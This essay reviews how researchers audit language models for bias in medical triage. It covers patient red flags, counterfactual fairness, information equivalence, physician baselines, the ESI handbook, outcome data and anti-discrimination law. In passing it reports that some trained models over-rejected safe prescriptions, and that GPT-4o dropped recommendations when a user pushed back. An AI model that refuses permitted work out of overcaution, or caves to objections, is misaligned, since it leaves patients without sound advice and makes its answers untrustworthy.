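The doctors' plans were free of errors in 73% of visits when the case was straightforward, 22% when the right plan depended on the patient's circumstances, and 9% when a medical complication was also present. The doctors were less likely to follow up clues about a patient's life than clues about a disease. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* reports that doctors who overlooked clues about a patient's life tended to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 per visit.

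The 2013 study looked for the same errors in the care of real patients, who secretly recorded their visits to 139 doctors in training at two Veterans Affairs clinics. The researchers searched the records and recordings for "red flags", clues that something in the patient's life might be affecting their health. They found 548 red flags and checked whether the doctor had asked about each one.

| Red flag | Times found | Times the doctor asked |
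|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 124 | 21 (17%) |
| Not taking medication | 74 | 35 (47%) |
| Poorly controlled diabetes | 68 | 30 (44%) |
| Repeated urgent-care visits | 22 | 1 (5%) |
| Repeated emergency visits | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| All red flags, including others | 548 | 177 (32%) |

To test models for bias, researchers add facts such as missed appointments or repeated emergency visits to vignettes, then usually check whether the answer becomes more or less urgent. According to Weiner and colleagues, the right response to such facts is to ask the patient what is going on. A model that must give a single urgency level can't do that, so the usual test excludes what may be the best answer.

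The doctors found 208 relevant circumstances by asking about a red flag or just listening, and they adapted the plan to 123 of them. Where the researchers could follow up the result, the problem improved in 68 of 96 cases (71%) when the plan took the circumstance into account and in 28 of 61 (46%) when it did not. The study was observational, so part of the gap may be because doctors addressed the problems that were easier to fix. The researchers also counted any improvement, however small, as a success.

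### Do language models make the same mistake?

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with actors on language models. Two from 2026 come close to parts of it.

*MedGuardBench* tests whether a model can judge if a prescription is safe for a particular patient. It contains 5,001 invented cases, each with a prescription and a patient profile of 20 items, such as allergies, kidney function and current drugs. Claude wrote the cases from drug reference works, and medical students checked about a tenth of them.

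The same drug can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another, but removing the patient's profile hardly changed the accuracy of models without special training. These models seem to have judged the prescription mostly by its wording. Models that Khosravi and colleagues trained on cases with profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than models trained the same way without profiles.

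But training also made some models overreact and reject a safe prescription just because the patient had a chronic illness or took several drugs. In one small Qwen model, false alarms rose from 10.0% to 24.6% of safe cases. Further training taught the model to write out how each risk applied to the patient before deciding, which lowered the rate to 17.1%. A model can therefore go from ignoring a patient's history to reacting to all of it, without learning to distinguish the parts that matter. The main results cover open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the profiles contain far more medical than social information.

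*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used real conversations from four countries in the Global South. The researchers scored the risk of each response twice, first without any information about the user and then with a profile of the user's lasting health information. About a quarter of the conversations that first seemed low-risk were rated high-risk once the profile was added, while only 5.6% to 9.9% of those that first seemed high-risk were rated low-risk. Giving everyone the same advice would treat users equally but put some of them in danger.

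Neither study tests whether a model follows up on a clue with a question. Researchers could test this by following the actors' scripts in a conversation with the model, mentioning the missed appointments and giving the reason only in response to a question about them.

### Which differences count as a disparity?

Researchers who study unequal care have long had to decide which differences to count as unfair. In 1999, the US Congress asked the Institute of Medicine to study racial and ethnic differences in care that known factors such as access did not explain. According to *Incorporating translational research with clinical research to increase effectiveness in healthcare*, the institute's 2002 report, *Unequal Treatment*, defined disparities as racial or ethnic differences in quality that do not come from access, clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment.

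In *Implementing the Institute of Medicine Definition of Disparities* (2006), Thomas McGuire and colleagues also excluded differences due to health and preferences, but they counted racial differences that arise through income and other socioeconomic factors as part of the disparity.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients in one racial group get a scan, compared with 48 of 100 in another. Of the 12-point gap, 4 points come from differences in illness and preferences, 5 arise because fewer people in the second group can afford the scan, and 3 have no known explanation. The disparity is 8 points if we count the difference in who can afford the scan, and 3 if we don't.

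McGuire and colleagues' approach is more useful for language models. A lack of money can explain why a patient didn't get a scan, but not why a model didn't recommend one. An audit that excluded differences due to access to care would also miss many of the effects of poverty it was supposed to find.

A model can be right to change its answer because of a patient's income, as when it recommends a cheaper drug to someone who is uninsured. The definition identifies which differences to count, but each one needs a medical or practical reason to be justified.

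### Counterfactual fairness, in symbols and in words

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They ask whether the answer would have been the same if this particular person had belonged to another group. Let A be the factor, with the actual value a and another possible value a′. Let X be everything else we know about the person, and Ŷ the model's answer. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every possible answer y:

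P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means that we imagine setting the factor to that value. The left side is the probability of an answer for the patient as he is. The right side is the probability of that answer for the same patient if the factor, and everything it causes, had been different.

Suppose a homeless man has had a cough for three weeks and has been sleeping in a shelter next to someone with tuberculosis. A model recommends a chest X-ray with a probability of 70%. If he had been housed, he would not have been exposed to tuberculosis, and the probability would have been 40%. Because the two probabilities differ, the model is not counterfactually fair. But the X-ray is medically appropriate, and a doctor who ordered it because of the exposure would not be counterfactually fair either.

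A path-specific version solves this by allowing the factor to affect the answer through some routes and not others. Let J stand for the facts through which it may legitimately act, and j for their actual values:

P(Ŷ(A←a, J←j) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, J←j) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here we imagine that the man has housing but has still been in contact with tuberculosis. If the model now recommends the X-ray with a probability of 68%, then 28 of the original 30 percentage points came from the contact and were justified. The other 2 came through routes we have not allowed, such as an association between homelessness and illness in general.

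A counterfactual pair is closer to the path-specific version, because it changes one line and leaves the other stated facts the same. But the formula doesn't determine which facts belong in J. It also assumes that we can hold those facts fixed, which is difficult when the text doesn't mention them.

### What a reader infers from "homeless"

When researchers add "homeless" to a vignette, readers can draw new conclusions about the patient even if the symptoms and vital signs stay the same. A doctor may reasonably suspect that the patient has been out in the cold, will find it hard to come back next week, or has an undiagnosed illness. A language model may have learned the same associations.

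Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey described this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018). In surveys about foreign policy, calling an invented country a democracy also changed people's beliefs about where it was. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they lead to the same beliefs about everything except the factor under test. With B for any unstated fact about the patient:

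P(B | version with the factor) = P(B | version without it)

If this condition is not met, a different answer may come from the factor itself or from something the reader inferred from it. Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies in experiments with people.

The simplest approach was to encourage readers not to draw such conclusions, and it did not work. Aljohani and colleagues tried something similar with their triage models. In the prompt, they listed facts to disregard and told the models to use only explicit information and not to infer missing findings, diagnoses or needs. Many answers still changed, but we don't know whether such inferences were the reason.

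Another remedy is to state the missing details. The vignette could say that the man is staying with his brother, has no other illnesses and has an appointment on Thursday. In the experiments, this made beliefs about the stated details and closely related ones more alike, but not other beliefs. It also changes the question, because a man with a place to stay and an appointment is not a typical homeless patient.

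The last remedy is to give the factor a cause that has nothing to do with the patient. For example, the man might have lost his home last week because the city closed his building over a crack in the foundations. His homelessness then tells us little about his earlier health. Dafoe and colleagues found that this approach can make all the background beliefs more alike. But it also brings problems, one of which is that being homeless for a week is different from living on the street for five years.

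Researchers can check whether a pair is information equivalent by asking the model about the unstated facts. If it gives the homeless man a 40% chance of having an undiagnosed illness and the housed man 10%, the pair fails the check. The model isn't necessarily biased, though, because homeless people may have more undiagnosed illness. If records showed that the true figures were 15% and 10%, the model would be right that the homeless man's risk is higher but would greatly exaggerate the difference.

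### Should a model send uninsured patients to the emergency room?

Wong sets out the best defence of models that send poorer patients to the emergency room more often, as they did in the headache case. An uninsured patient may not be able to see a doctor soon, so advice to book an appointment can be useless. US emergency rooms must treat emergencies whether or not the patient can pay. Doctors also consider such circumstances when they plan care.

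Poor access to care doesn't change the chance that a patient has a dangerous illness, but it raises the benefit of going to the emergency room today. Suppose that for a patient who can get an appointment this week, the benefit of going with a serious illness is 9 times the harm of going without one. By the earlier formula, the threshold for going is 1 ÷ (9 + 1) = 10%. For a patient who would otherwise get no care, the benefit might be 19 times the harm, which lowers the threshold to 1 ÷ (19 + 1) = 5%. A patient with a 6.5% chance of serious illness should therefore go if she has no other way to see a doctor, and book an appointment if she can get one this week.

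The access argument is sound but incomplete, because the uninsured patient may also get a large bill. If that bill doubles the harm of an unnecessary visit, the threshold rises again to 2 ÷ (19 + 2), or 9.5%, almost where it started.

One of Wong's four replies to the argument is that a ZIP code describes an area, not a person. This doesn't apply to a patient who says "I'm uninsured", although even she may have a cheap clinic nearby. It is a better objection to guessing a patient's circumstances from her ZIP code, though QRISK3 and PREVENT also apply area averages to individuals. They do so because a patient can't say whether she will have a heart attack in the next ten years, whereas she can tell a chatbot whether she is able to see a doctor this week if it asks.

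Wong also objects that the models' responses don't include the assumption. A doctor who recommends the emergency room because of poor access can say so, and the patient can correct a mistake. When patients stated their circumstances, 26% of the responses contained words about access, cost or insurance, but almost all of these were incidental. The objection therefore applies to stated facts too, but it concerns the explanation, and the advice could still be right. It is more serious when the model guesses, because a patient who gave only a ZIP code has no reason to suspect that the model assumed anything about her income.

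When patients raise their own circumstances, it is harder to object that they asked a medical question and got an answer shaped by a social judgment. Someone who adds "I'm uninsured" to a list of symptoms probably wants advice that takes it into account. Such statements also left Gemini's severity ratings almost unchanged. But someone who gives a ZIP code may expect the address of a nearby clinic, and has not asked the model to estimate what she can afford.

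Wong's strongest reply is that everyone with these symptoms needs an urgent examination, including richer patients with good access to care. This argument holds whether the patient's circumstances are stated or guessed, but it depends on the headache being dangerous. It doesn't apply to a milder complaint that could wait two days, and in that case a patient who says she can't get an appointment has a good case for different advice.

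A model can often avoid the guess. It could tell every patient with this headache, "You need to be examined today. If you can't see a doctor today, go to the emergency room." For the milder complaint, it could say that the patient should see a doctor within two days, and ask whether she can.

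## Who or what can decide whether a given difference is justified?

No single authority can settle every case. Clinicians can give an opinion on almost any difference, but they often disagree and may share the bias being tested for. Guidelines are more consistent but seldom mention a patient's social circumstances. Outcomes can show that a change was harmful if the records show how ill people were and not just what care they received. The law forbids some reasons for treating patients differently, but it protects people with many illnesses far better than it protects people who are poor.

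### Physicians as the baseline

The most direct method is to ask physicians what each case requires and count how often a model recommends something else. The 2025 study of nine models by Omar, Soffer and colleagues compared each answer with a physician-derived baseline and with the model's own answer to the unlabeled case. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that for some LGBTQIA+ patients the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. The baseline can show that a label moved an answer away from what physicians thought appropriate, whereas the unlabeled case can only show that the label changed the answer.

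In an earlier, smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) identified cases where at least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment only when the patient had a label. Two physicians reviewed these cases and found no clinical reason for the assessment. One patient was a 70-year-old with a history of high blood pressure and severe chest pain spreading to the back, which can mean a tear in the body's main artery. The models recommended the assessment if this patient was unhoused or Black, and also if the patient was heterosexual, so mentioning any sexual orientation may have been enough.

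A baseline with one right answer per case assumes that the label should make no difference. That assumption is safe for a torn artery, but not for every case. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that depression is more common among homeless people, so a doctor might reasonably ask a homeless patient about mood even when the symptoms give no reason to. They think the increase they found was too large for this to explain. Physicians could test that by also judging the labeled version of each case and giving their reasons.

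The researchers also put the question to GPT-4o, challenging it on 40 cases in which it had recommended an assessment only for the labeled patient. The model openly gave the patient's group as a reason in 30 cases, and it withdrew 20 of those recommendations. It withdrew four of the other ten. This is weak evidence that the withdrawn recommendations were wrong, because language models often back down when a user objects.

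Physicians sometimes have a smaller role. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), physicians validated the 500 emergency cases on which GPT-5 was no less sensitive to labels than GPT-4o. Validating the cases makes them more credible but does not show which changes in the model's answers were mistakes.

### Asking whether the ideal answers should differ

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, built a method that doesn't assume one right answer. The team, mostly at Google, showed raters two medical questions that differed only in something like the patient's race, location or other illnesses, along with the answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. Raters then answered three questions:

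1. Do the ideal answers to these two questions differ?
2. How do the actual answers differ?
3. Taken together, do the answers indicate bias?

Asking the first question can reveal both kinds of error. If the ideal answers are the same, a difference between the actual answers may be bias. If the ideal answers differ, as when a change of country makes a different infection more likely, giving the same answer twice may be an error.

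Eleven physicians and nine health equity experts, five of whom also had medical training, rated 102 pairs written by hand and 200 written by a model. Three raters from each group judged every handwritten pair. Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of these ratings and equity experts in 18.3%.

When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the actual answers differed in content, as one would hope. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, how often they reported bias had no clear relationship to how similar the actual answers were. The method therefore gave the least guidance on these pairs, where it was needed most, and Pfohl and colleagues conclude that it needs refining for them.

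Raters also disagreed about which pairs those were. The published agreement scores imply that two physicians gave the same answer to the first question about 64% of the time, and two equity experts about 50%. Choosing at random among "yes", "no" and "unsure" would produce 33% agreement, but chance agreement is higher when one answer is much more popular than the others. On a score that corrects for this, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, physicians scored 0.28 and equity experts −0.07.

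Agreement about bias looks better until we make the same allowance. Two physicians agreed about 75% of the time. But they called only 12.7% of pairs biased, so if each had scattered that many "yes" answers at random, they would have agreed even more often:

0.873² + 0.127² = 78%

Raters can also agree and be wrong. One of Med-PaLM 2's answers repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White people, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Speed may have contributed, since the physicians' median time per item across all the rating tasks was just over a minute.

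Whether an answer is judged biased also depends on who rates it. In a separate set of 238 single answers, a majority of the physicians rating each answer saw bias in 1.7% of cases, compared with 8.0% for a majority of equity experts and 21.0% for a majority of US consumers. Pfohl and colleagues leave open the possibilities that consumers may notice things experts miss or may see bias where a medical reason exists.

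### When clinicians share the bias

A model that gives less weight to a psychiatric patient's chest pain will match the baseline and pass the audit if physicians would do the same. Physicians' judgments may well be biased. Zhang cites a study of US emergency visits in which Black men had a 41% higher chance of undertriage than White women.

Choosing more experienced raters may not help. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) cites research in which experienced nurses tended to undertriage and less experienced ones to overtriage. It reports that nurses are about 59% accurate in assigning the overall ESI level, and about 43% accurate in the step where they decide whether a patient is at high risk.

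Researchers can reduce the problem by showing each physician only one version of a case, as one of the studies of message wording did, so that physicians can't adjust their answers to look fair. If the group that reads "history of schizophrenia" still rates the case as less urgent than the other group does, physicians respond to the label too, but we would need their reasons to tell whether that response is justified.

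### What the triage handbook decides

Everyone who applies a guideline correctly gets the same answer, and researchers can build test cases around it. Tessler and colleagues based their dizziness cases on published diagnostic frameworks. When the symptoms alone determine the answer under such a framework, any shift caused by the patient's income is an error. But Tessler and colleagues found the largest shifts in ambiguous cases, where a framework is least likely to determine the answer.

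The fifth edition of the ESI handbook is an example of how specific a guideline can be. It gives quite specific instructions on several facts that researchers have tested or could test.

| Fact about the patient or hospital | What the handbook tells the nurse |
|---|---|
| On chemotherapy, with a fever | Level 2 |
| Organ transplant, with signs of infection | Level 2 |
| Suicidal now | Level 2 |
| Survivor of domestic violence | An example of severe distress, which can justify level 2 |
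| Past psychiatric illness or substance use | Beware of bias and stigma; no level given |
| Crowded department | Must not change the level |
| Arrival by car instead of ambulance | Must not stand in the way of level 1 |
| Repeated visits, or once left against medical advice | No specific rule |
| Income, insurance or housing | No specific rule |

Nurses following the handbook also interpret vital signs in light of the patient's history and medicines. Beta blockers, for example, slow the heart, so a patient who is losing blood may still have a normal pulse. A model that ignored all history would not account for the drug's effect.

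These instructions help judge whether some of the differences described earlier are justified. In Aljohani and colleagues' audit, a concern about safety at home made one model rate children as more urgent, against the instructions in the prompt. The entry on domestic violence partly supports the higher rating, although a concern about safety is not the same as known violence. Crowding, another of the audit's eighteen factors, should not affect the level, because the entry on crowding says the level should reflect the patient's risk and not the number of free beds.

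Poverty is harder to judge because the ESI handbook doesn't mention it, and this omission can be read in two ways. It could mean that income is irrelevant, because the ESI level depends only on current risk and expected resources. Or it could mean that the nurse may use judgment. If a man with an infected wound sleeps outdoors, his housing affects his risk even though no rule mentions it. The first reading works well for insurance, which tells a nurse little about current risk. The second makes more sense for housing, as long as the nurse can say what the added risk is.

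A guideline can also reinforce bias. The Emergency Nurses Association acknowledges that some practice cases in the fourth edition did so and led to poor decisions, particularly about sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and anxiety. An audit that used those cases as its answer key would have marked some biased answers as correct.

### What happened to the patient afterwards

Researchers can use patient outcomes to judge a difference without deciding whether the fact behind it is relevant. In their triage experiment, Jarrett and colleagues knew which patient in each pair had later deteriorated, so they could call a change in the pair's order harmful whether or not they considered frequent visits relevant.

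A single pair is weak evidence, because a patient with a 10% risk of deteriorating will sometimes deteriorate while a patient with a 20% risk does not. Over thousands of pairs, these chance outcomes average out. If an added line often moves patients who deteriorate down the list and seldom moves them up, it does harm.

This works only if the recorded outcome reflects the illness. Each of the usual outcomes also depends on other things.

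| Recorded outcome | What else affects it |
|---|---|
| Admission to hospital | Free beds, and whether the patient has somewhere safe to go |
| Intensive care | Free beds, doctors' habits, the patient's wishes |
| A confirmed diagnosis | Whether anyone ordered the test |
| Death within 30 days | How quickly and how well doctors treated the patient |
| Cost of care | Insurance, prices, access to a doctor |

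The best-known failure involved a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated that as a measure of how ill they were. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also describes this case.

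Black patients at the score that led to automatic selection had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit that used cost as its outcome would have found nothing wrong.

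Diagnoses can mislead in the same way. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have chest pain and a psychiatric history, and another 1,000 have chest pain but no psychiatric history. In each group, 100 patients are having a heart attack. Doctors run the blood test for heart attack on 90 of those 100 patients in the group without a psychiatric history, but on only 60 in the group with one. Heart attacks in untested patients go unrecorded, so the records show a lower rate among patients with a psychiatric history even though the true rates are equal.

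| | Real heart attacks | Tested and recorded | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 100 | 90 | 9% |
| Psychiatric history | 100 | 60 | 6% |

In the records, a psychiatric history now appears to lower the risk by a third. A model that gave these patients lower priority would seem to follow the evidence, although that evidence came from the doctors' failure to test.

Good care can distort records as well. If nurses rush every chemotherapy patient into treatment, few of those patients will deteriorate, and chemotherapy will look harmless in the records. So although deterioration and death are better standards than cost, they are not neutral. The most reliable data would come from a hospital that gave everyone with chest pain the same tests and followed all of them for a month, including those it sent home.

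Even perfect outcome data would not settle whether some differences in a model's answers are justified. Such data could show whether an uninsured man does better on a cheaper drug, but not what a patient should want from treatment.

### What the law forbids

Two US laws bear most directly on these questions. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bars disability discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services clarified in a rule that a hospital may not deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, or because it thinks a disabled person's life is worth less.

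One provision closely resembles a counterfactual pair. If a disabled patient seeks treatment for a symptom or condition separate from the disability, the hospital may not withhold clinically appropriate treatment that it would offer a similar patient without the disability. For example, a man with schizophrenia and chest pain would be compared with a man who has the same chest pain but no schizophrenia.

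The rule still allows clinical judgment. A hospital may refuse a treatment for a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason, such as a drug's dangerous interaction with the patient's other medicines. The reason must concern what the treatment would do for this patient.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 applies to tools that support decisions about patient care, whether or not they use AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A language model that reads whole charts will take in age, sex and disability for almost every patient, so it should fall under the rule. But the rule sets no limit on how often a model's answer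 may change with these characteristics, and "reasonable efforts" could mean anything from sending the vendor a questionnaire to running a full audit.

The law protects people with many illnesses because it defines disability broadly. The definition covers anyone who has a physical or mental condition that substantially limits a major life activity, has a record of such a condition, or is regarded as having one. A patient who recovered from severe depression years ago can therefore still be protected from assumptions based on the old chart entry. The definition mostly excludes current illegal drug use, but a hospital may not use it as a reason to refuse health care to someone otherwise entitled to that care.

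Income has no such protection, because Section 1557 takes its list from four older civil-rights laws, and none of them covers poverty. A separate law on emergency care offers some protection. It requires hospitals that have emergency departments and take part in Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, to examine anyone who comes in with a possible emergency, and it bars them from delaying the examination to ask about insurance. The law doesn't cover a chatbot that a patient consults at home before deciding whether to go to the hospital.

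Both 2024 rules have been challenged in court. Texas and 16 other states sued over the Section 504 rule in September 2024, and in October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the Section 1557 rule on gender identity. Neither case had removed the provisions described here by the end of 2025. A court decision or a new administration can change rules like these, so a hospital has to check the current version before relying on it.

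British law makes a similar distinction, but both its protection and its exception are broader. The Equality Act 2010 protects disabled people from unfavorable treatment because of something that results from their disability, unless the treatment is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If depression makes a woman miss appointments, a clinic that penalizes her for missing them may have to justify the penalty. In a model audit, "missed appointments" would look like a neutral fact about her past use of care.

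The same Act requires public bodies in Scotland and Wales, including health boards, to take account of inequalities linked to social and economic disadvantage when they make strategic decisions. This duty has applied in Scotland since 2018 and in Wales since 2021. Buying a triage system for a whole region could well be a strategic decision. But an individual patient can't sue for a breach of the duty, so it would be little help to someone the system had given low priority.

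### One man's chest pain, judged four ways

In the earlier example, a model rates a 52-year-old man with chest pain as level 2 and sends him for an electrocardiogram and blood tests. When we add that he has schizophrenia and takes an antipsychotic drug, the model in this invented example lowers him to level 3 and drops the blood tests. It also adds a mental health assessment and advises a closer look at the electrocardiogram because of the drug.

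| Change | Physicians | ESI handbook | Outcomes | US law (2024 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, no blood tests | Most would probably object, but some may make the same error | Wrong: suspicious chest pain is level 2 | Harmful if he is having a heart attack, though poor records could hide this | Probably forbidden if a similar man without schizophrenia would get the tests |
| Mental health assessment | Likely to disagree | No rule unless he is in severe distress or a danger to himself or others, for example | Unknown without data on benefits and delays | Allowed as an addition, doubtful as a substitute |
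| Closer look at the electrocardiogram | Justified | Outside its scope | Hard to test, because dangerous rhythms are rare | Allowed, because the reason is clinical |

The handbook is the most useful of the four for judging the lower priority. It puts active chest pain that might come from the heart at level 2, and nothing in it lowers that level for a psychiatric history. Physicians might reach the same answer less reliably. Outcome records could even support the model's answer if they came from hospitals that had tested too few psychiatric patients. We should then trust the handbook over the records, because the low recorded rate of heart problems in these patients may result from the error we are trying to detect.

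They disagree most about the mental health assessment. The two physicians in the 2024 study saw no clinical reason for one in similar cases, but those patients had no psychiatric diagnosis. One physician might want to know whether this man has stopped taking his medicine or is hearing voices. Another might fear that once a psychiatrist is involved, everyone will stop thinking about his heart. The timing of the assessment matters more than the assessment itself. It could help him after the electrocardiogram and blood tests, but doing it first could delay treatment until doctors can no longer save heart muscle.

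Of the four, physicians are best able to recognize that the closer look at the electrocardiogram is justified, because they know what the drug can do to the heart.

If the added fact were that he sleeps in a shelter, Sections 504 and 1557 would no longer help him unless he also had a disability or belonged to another protected group. The handbook has no rule about shelters, but his chest pain puts him at priority level 2 regardless.
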